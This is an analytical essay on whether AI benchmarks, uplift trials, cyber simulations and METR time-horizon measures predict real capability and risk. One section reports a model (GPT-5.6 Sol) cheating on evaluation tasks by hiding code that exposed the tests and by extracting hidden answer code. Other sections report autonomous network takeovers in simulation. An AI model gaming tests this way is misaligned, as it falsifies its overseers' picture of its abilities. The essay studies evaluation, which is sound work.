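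Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

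The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI increased output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older projects fits with the METR trial, whose participants also worked on mature projects. AI may lack some ability needed for old, complicated code, but the company's newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference.

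The bottleneck was review. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company had given developers AI tools without usage limits, which made it an unusually favourable setting for AI, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

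| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted contrast between 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

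The researchers explain the difference with an economic model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage that gives both equal weight (the weights are invented here), output is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and increasing X tenfold raises Y by 26%. Increasing X further has no noticeable effect.

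This is good evidence of a bottleneck, but it does not show why people hold up the process. They may be slow to approve good code, or the code may be poor enough to need a lot of checking, in which case the AI's limited ability is part of the cause. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly. In four app stores, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be bad, or users may not have discovered them yet.

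### Two attempts at AI research

AI agents that could do research by themselves might greatly speed up AI development, so funders are particularly interested in whether they can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

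The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

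The agents worked almost entirely alone, so slow colleagues and slow adoption can't explain these failures. Their poor judgement about which experiments would settle the question looks like a missing ability. They also exceeded the nine-page limit for their papers, which looks more like unreliability. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had similar problems, so a badly chosen harness was probably not the only cause.

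Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The authors had also spent months on their papers, so the comparison does not show that people would have succeeded in six days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is also uncertain how much AI development depends on open-ended research. A developer could speed up its work considerably by having agents do the engineering while its own researchers choose the experiments. These failures are therefore evidence against AI doing research alone, but only weak evidence against AI rapidly accelerating research led by people.

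### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks from people's jobs, so their scores should better reflect how well AI does real work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, includes tasks such as writing legal briefs and nursing plans. Professionals compare the AI's version with an expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the next month, uses whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video games. The AI's work is judged on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

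AI systems from late 2025 looked close to professional level on GDPval but far below it on the Remote Labor Index. At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert on just under half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects to an acceptable standard. GDPval's tasks are more self-contained, whereas a freelance project in the Index may involve many files that all have to fit together. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the gap still shows that "real work" is too vague a description for a trigger.

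In both tests the AI works without colleagues, so a low score reflects missing ability, unreliability or poor elicitation. A high score could still overstate how much the AI would change office work. METR suspects that its findings about SWE-bench also apply to GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs. A model may produce a good brief from a complete set of documents but be much less useful when the client has sent only half of them.

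### Where work has changed

Programming has changed substantially. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States and had increased developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and monthly spending on its main AI tool had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. In a later survey of code reviewers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% had never used AI for review. Among developers like these, slow adoption can no longer explain much of the gap.

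Bottlenecks can also shrink. The company responded to its backlog by having AI review more code. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not reverse changes more often, although that measure would miss many defects. But AI review may not be enough by itself, since *Level Up!* found no sign that it eliminates the difficulty of handling so much new code.

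A funder who was reassured by slow human review would have seen part of that obstacle disappear within months. The change also created a safety problem that benchmark scores had not revealed. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so people were examining a smaller proportion of the code just as AI began to write most of it. Funding better ways to check that code would be reasonable whether or not a benchmark had been saturated.

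## Knowledge tests and trials of dangerous capability

Studies of programmers and patients are only indirect evidence about people who want to do harm. Researchers mainly use three methods to find out whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They ask a model questions about the subject, give it a complete task to do by itself, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

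Treating a high score on a question test as a warning assumes that a user could get the same answers from the model, recognise them as correct and act on them. Testing whether the model can complete a whole task by itself avoids this assumption because no user is involved. An uplift study tests users working with the model, though on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

### Biology questions and expert level

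LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, appeared in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts with internet access scored.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well people or models can work out why an experiment has failed. In early 2025, the year the test came out, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). SecureBio later tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

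The experts averaged only 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, but the format is harsh. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the test-taker must choose every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, and no wrong ones. Random guessing succeeds at best about one time in 16, compared with one in four on WMDP, a 2024 test of weapons-related knowledge with four options per question.

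Published VCT scores are not always comparable because the number of questions varies. Hindustan Times reports 322 questions, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 and gives results only for the 107 that need no images.

AISI found that models also outperform PhD-level experts on less rigid tests, including open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information. But some hard tasks still distinguished between models, and recent gains came mostly on hard tasks thought to matter for real risks.

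A newer test with a similar name is far from saturated. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked for the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model passed too easily and graded answers against what the laboratory had decided, so a different but sensible experiment could lose points.

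### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The trial, led by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

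Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
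|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

A null result like this can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial could not detect the difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

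Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial with so few successes would detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

Suppose the funder had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or had no effect. The trial would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so learning only that the result was not significant should lower her estimate of the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative were a tripling, her estimate should fall from 50% to 22%.

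The trial was much more informative about large effects. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as the forecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecasters clearly overestimated what beginners could do with these models in eight weeks, though they also overestimated how well the group without AI would do.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. This is probably the most useful number from the trial, but they devised the analysis afterwards, and it describes single tasks rather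 than the whole sequence.

The partial results were in the same direction. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Real misuse would be harder than the trial in some respects, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the trial's conditions also limited how much AI could help. Participants had only four hours of training in using it, could consult it only during sessions, and in 40% of cases never showed it a picture. People who used it more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

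### Why the models did not help more

Some people took the null result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another part of the explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task.

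Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination that could work. Of those, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41% at the physical stage. The original coding had instead counted the 56 participants who requested the right materials, many of whom had also requested wrong ones. That put the success rate at 21% and made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

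The 41% may be too favourable, because people who chose correctly might also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, even though some of them had outscored most virologists on the VCT. High scores on that troubleshooting test did not guarantee sound advice to a beginner who could not spot an error.

This finding makes the null result less reassuring about newer models, because manual skill improves slowly but model errors can disappear with the next release. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. But as of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, and better advice in a retest does not show that beginners would succeed with it.

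### Trials at a computer

AI helped beginners much more when they could do the whole task on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten without a scientific background answered questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI.

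AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's main figure, 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two trials also used different tasks and measures, so the size of the difference in uplift is uncertain.

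On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and beginners may have had longer. On a test of molecular biology, the experts stayed ahead, with 32.5% against 25.3%. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where beginners scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the literature.

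Models often did better alone than beginners did when using them, as in the medical study with members of the public. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for beginners using them. This suggests that people could gain more from existing models as they learn to use them.

Six of the eight task sets were question tests. The study is therefore good evidence that beginners can get expert-level answers from a model, which the VCT alone could not show, but it provides no evidence about whether they could carry out the work.

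Anthropic tested more skilled users in a 2026 planning exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. The first people AI makes dangerous may be those who already have laboratory skills, and a null result with beginners provides little evidence about them.

### Complete attacks on a simulated network

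Computer security is easier to test realistically, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network on its own. Short exercises called capture-the-flag challenges ask the model to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One security company told Axios that it had concluded by the end of 2025 that public tests of this kind were "totally saturated".

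AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

This rate would have been hard to predict from the short exercises. A model that completed each of 32 independent steps 73% of the time would finish the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. Finishing 3 times in 10 requires a success rate of roughly 96% per step. The simulation's steps may be easier than the expert exercises, and a model can retry a failed step. The short exercises gave the right general warning, but only the complete attack showed that the model could keep going long enough to take over a network.

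AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only 10 attempts each, two equally capable versions that succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Together, the two results are good evidence of improvement.

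Complete tasks are better at proving an ability than at ruling it out. The Cooling Tower simulation includes industrial control systems, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so its earlier failure there was little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. Running only a few attempts adds to the problem, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

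The results of short and complete tests probably agree more closely in hacking than in biology, because the model doesn't need a person to do physical work or a beginner to ask it the right questions. The simulations lack some of a real network's defences, start after the attacker has gained access, and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

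### Realism costs time

AISI published its first Mythos Preview results in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. A team of four had worked on it for more than a year before publication. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they cannot run a trial like this for every model.

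One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, while creating the VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench an estimated $2.9 million. A question test costs little to reuse on a new model, but that saving matters less if models saturate the test within months. The author considers skilled staff scarcer than money and proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything useful.

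A repeat trial might also have to be larger. If about 6.6% of beginners again succeeded without AI, a trial of the same size would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting an increase of 15 percentage points, the METR author's example of a larger uplift. But an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require about 600 people, by a standard approximation. Trials of teams of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

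### Acting on knowledge tests in the meantime

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that society should not rely on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection, because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. If manual skill is a smaller obstacle than experts assumed, then knowledge, which question tests measure, must be a larger one.

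Waiting for a trial may also leave too little time to respond. The METR author thinks filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after a trial had shown serious uplift would have no filters ready. By the time of the laboratory trial, several developers had tightened safeguards as a precaution.

The main reply is that question tests have already misled people about biology. Models had beaten experts on the tests, and forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the laboratory, but slightly fewer people completed the work with AI than without it. The METR author says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Precautions also have drawbacks, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions will block some legitimate research. Another model passing the tests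 is now so widely expected that it should hardly change the funder's estimate.

Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different decisions. Expert-level scores justify building safeguards and testing them on a small scale, which takes months and is easy to reverse, but they are weak grounds for imposing strict filters on every biologist.

The METR author's proposal for twice-yearly trials also depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds serious uplift from a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public, so a developer planning to publish a model's files has a much stronger reason to act on a knowledge test without waiting for a trial to finish.

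## Measures without a fixed top score

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast future AI systems' test scores when tests hard enough for those systems do not yet exist. Some researchers therefore use measures with no maximum score, such as the length of task a model can finish or the number of previously unsolved problems it solves. A funder can follow such a measure for years and set a threshold for action well before any model reaches it.

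### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known of these measures, METR's time horizon. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

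METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Someone who gives up after ten hours does not affect the figure. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as:

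p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that k is about 0.82 and determine the rest of the curve.

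| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It completes about a quarter of eight-hour tasks but fails a third of one-hour tasks, so it reaches 80% only on much shorter ones. If the curve were steeper, with k equal to 2, the 80% horizon would be 69 minutes. Extending the actual curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would make the result unusable.

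A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks of that length, and the model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for work much longer than its 80% horizon.

### What the values have been

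In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
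| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

With METR's new tasks, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, though the models had not changed. This made progress look faster: since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 89 days counting only from 2024, but still 196 days counting from 2019. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says it added them without rigid selection criteria and that they probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

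### Where the time horizon runs out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its collection includes tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Of the 228 tasks, 31 were thought to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

With so few long tasks, chance can strongly affect the estimates. If a model solves about 65% of 31 tasks, chance could move that result by 17 percentage points in either direction. On a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, this would raise or lower the horizon by a factor of two to three. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier,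 and that the jump encouraged talk of acceleration. He could not tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the tasks limit what can be measured reliably even though the scale has no maximum.

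A similar measure, the time horizon for tasks that a model must do without writing out any reasoning, had the same problem in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra nearly saturated the tasks, so the estimate ranged from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The same project had earlier forecast that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Even the low end of the range was therefore a surprise, so a measure near its limit can still give useful evidence if someone recorded a forecast beforehand.

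METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Because this is a second-hand account of a result on new tasks, it is safer to treat the one-week horizon as a rough estimate than to add it to the earlier trend line.

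The update also covers work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reporting only a single horizon of about a week would not show this difference between work a computer can grade and work it cannot.

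### A model that cheated

A model's time horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

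| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, though the ability to find a hole in a test's defences should worry a security team. Leaving the attempts out removed all the results for several of the long tasks, where METR already had the least data. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

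METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable judgement, but it depended on ordinary benchmarks because the open-ended measure could not support it alone. Seven months earlier, METR had relied more on the time horizon. It had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, and even the top of that range supported its finding of low risk.

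A funder who had planned to act at 24 hours would have acted on GPT-5.6 Sol's result under two of the three rules for treating cheating, but not under the other. She needs to choose a rule before the result comes in. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different approach and combines existing benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

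score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer fits all three at once to the scores of many models on many tests, so nobody has to decide beforehand which tests are hard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27% on it, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Suppose next that model A takes an old test and a new one and scores 50% on the new one, while model B takes only the new one and scores 75%. If a is again 0.1, B belongs 11 points above A, and A's score on the old test links B to every earlier model that took that test. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test. The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning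 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and models, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent trend.

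The index has no maximum score, but each test in it does. In the invented example, improving from 50% to 51% on a test raises the ability score by 0.4 points, while improving from 97% to 98% raises it by 4.2, or more than three months of progress at the current rate. One faulty question can therefore change a leading model's ability score substantially if most of the tests it took are nearly saturated. Epoch AI has to keep adding hard tests to keep the top of the scale meaningful. The index also has any gaps that its tests share, including a shortage of work that people must judge by eye.

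### Faster training and solved problems

Other open-ended measures track a practical result. Anthropic, for example, reports how many times faster its models can make a small training program run. These are the company's own figures, and the speedup depends heavily on the starting program. A program that wastes nine-tenths of its time can become ten times faster, but once that waste is removed, an equally skilled model may gain only a few per cent more. The number of operations the processor can perform per second also limits the speedup.

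METR's independent version starts from a program that people have already improved through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. They did this in 82 steps that made training about 33 times as fast, or roughly 4% faster per step. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the program and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise.

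METR turned these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI would achieve more. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and another AI model's guesses. Still, the measure is harder to inflate than a raw multiple, and it expresses progress in money, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to replace researchers.

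Measurements of how much AI speeds people up are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. The staff may have exaggerated, but both numbers could also be accurate, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

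Mathematicians will not run out of unsolved problems, and these problems have no answer key to leak. But a count of solved problems gives each one equal weight. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives as an example of recent progress a problem that AI helped settle in 2026 after 87 years, yet it adds no more to the total than a problem that nobody had seriously tried. The easiest problems also tend to be solved first, so a steady rate of solutions may conceal rising ability. The attempts on FrontierMath Erdős showed that the total also depends on how much someone spends. A developer can also hold back its proofs and publish hundreds on one day, as OpenAI did, which makes the count jump on a date that has more to do with publicity than with ability.

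### What the critics object to

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty, because a task that takes a person longer is not always harder for a machine. He also mocks the claim, which people drew from the graph, that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy one-hour tasks, when models still miscounted the letters in a word. He is right about other kinds of work, and METR concedes the point, saying it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But the method only requires that models fail more often on longer tasks, and within software they do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data, and found similar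 exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no colleagues or competitors, and rarely penalize mistakes. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias grew with task length, which METR cannot rule out because it has timed people on so few of its longest tasks.

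Naam's objection is the most damaging for planning because it uses records of real work. He calculates from data published by the companies that AI agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who don't already know the project. Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three to four, or at most about two doublings, which would delay the same abilities by about eight months on the current trend.

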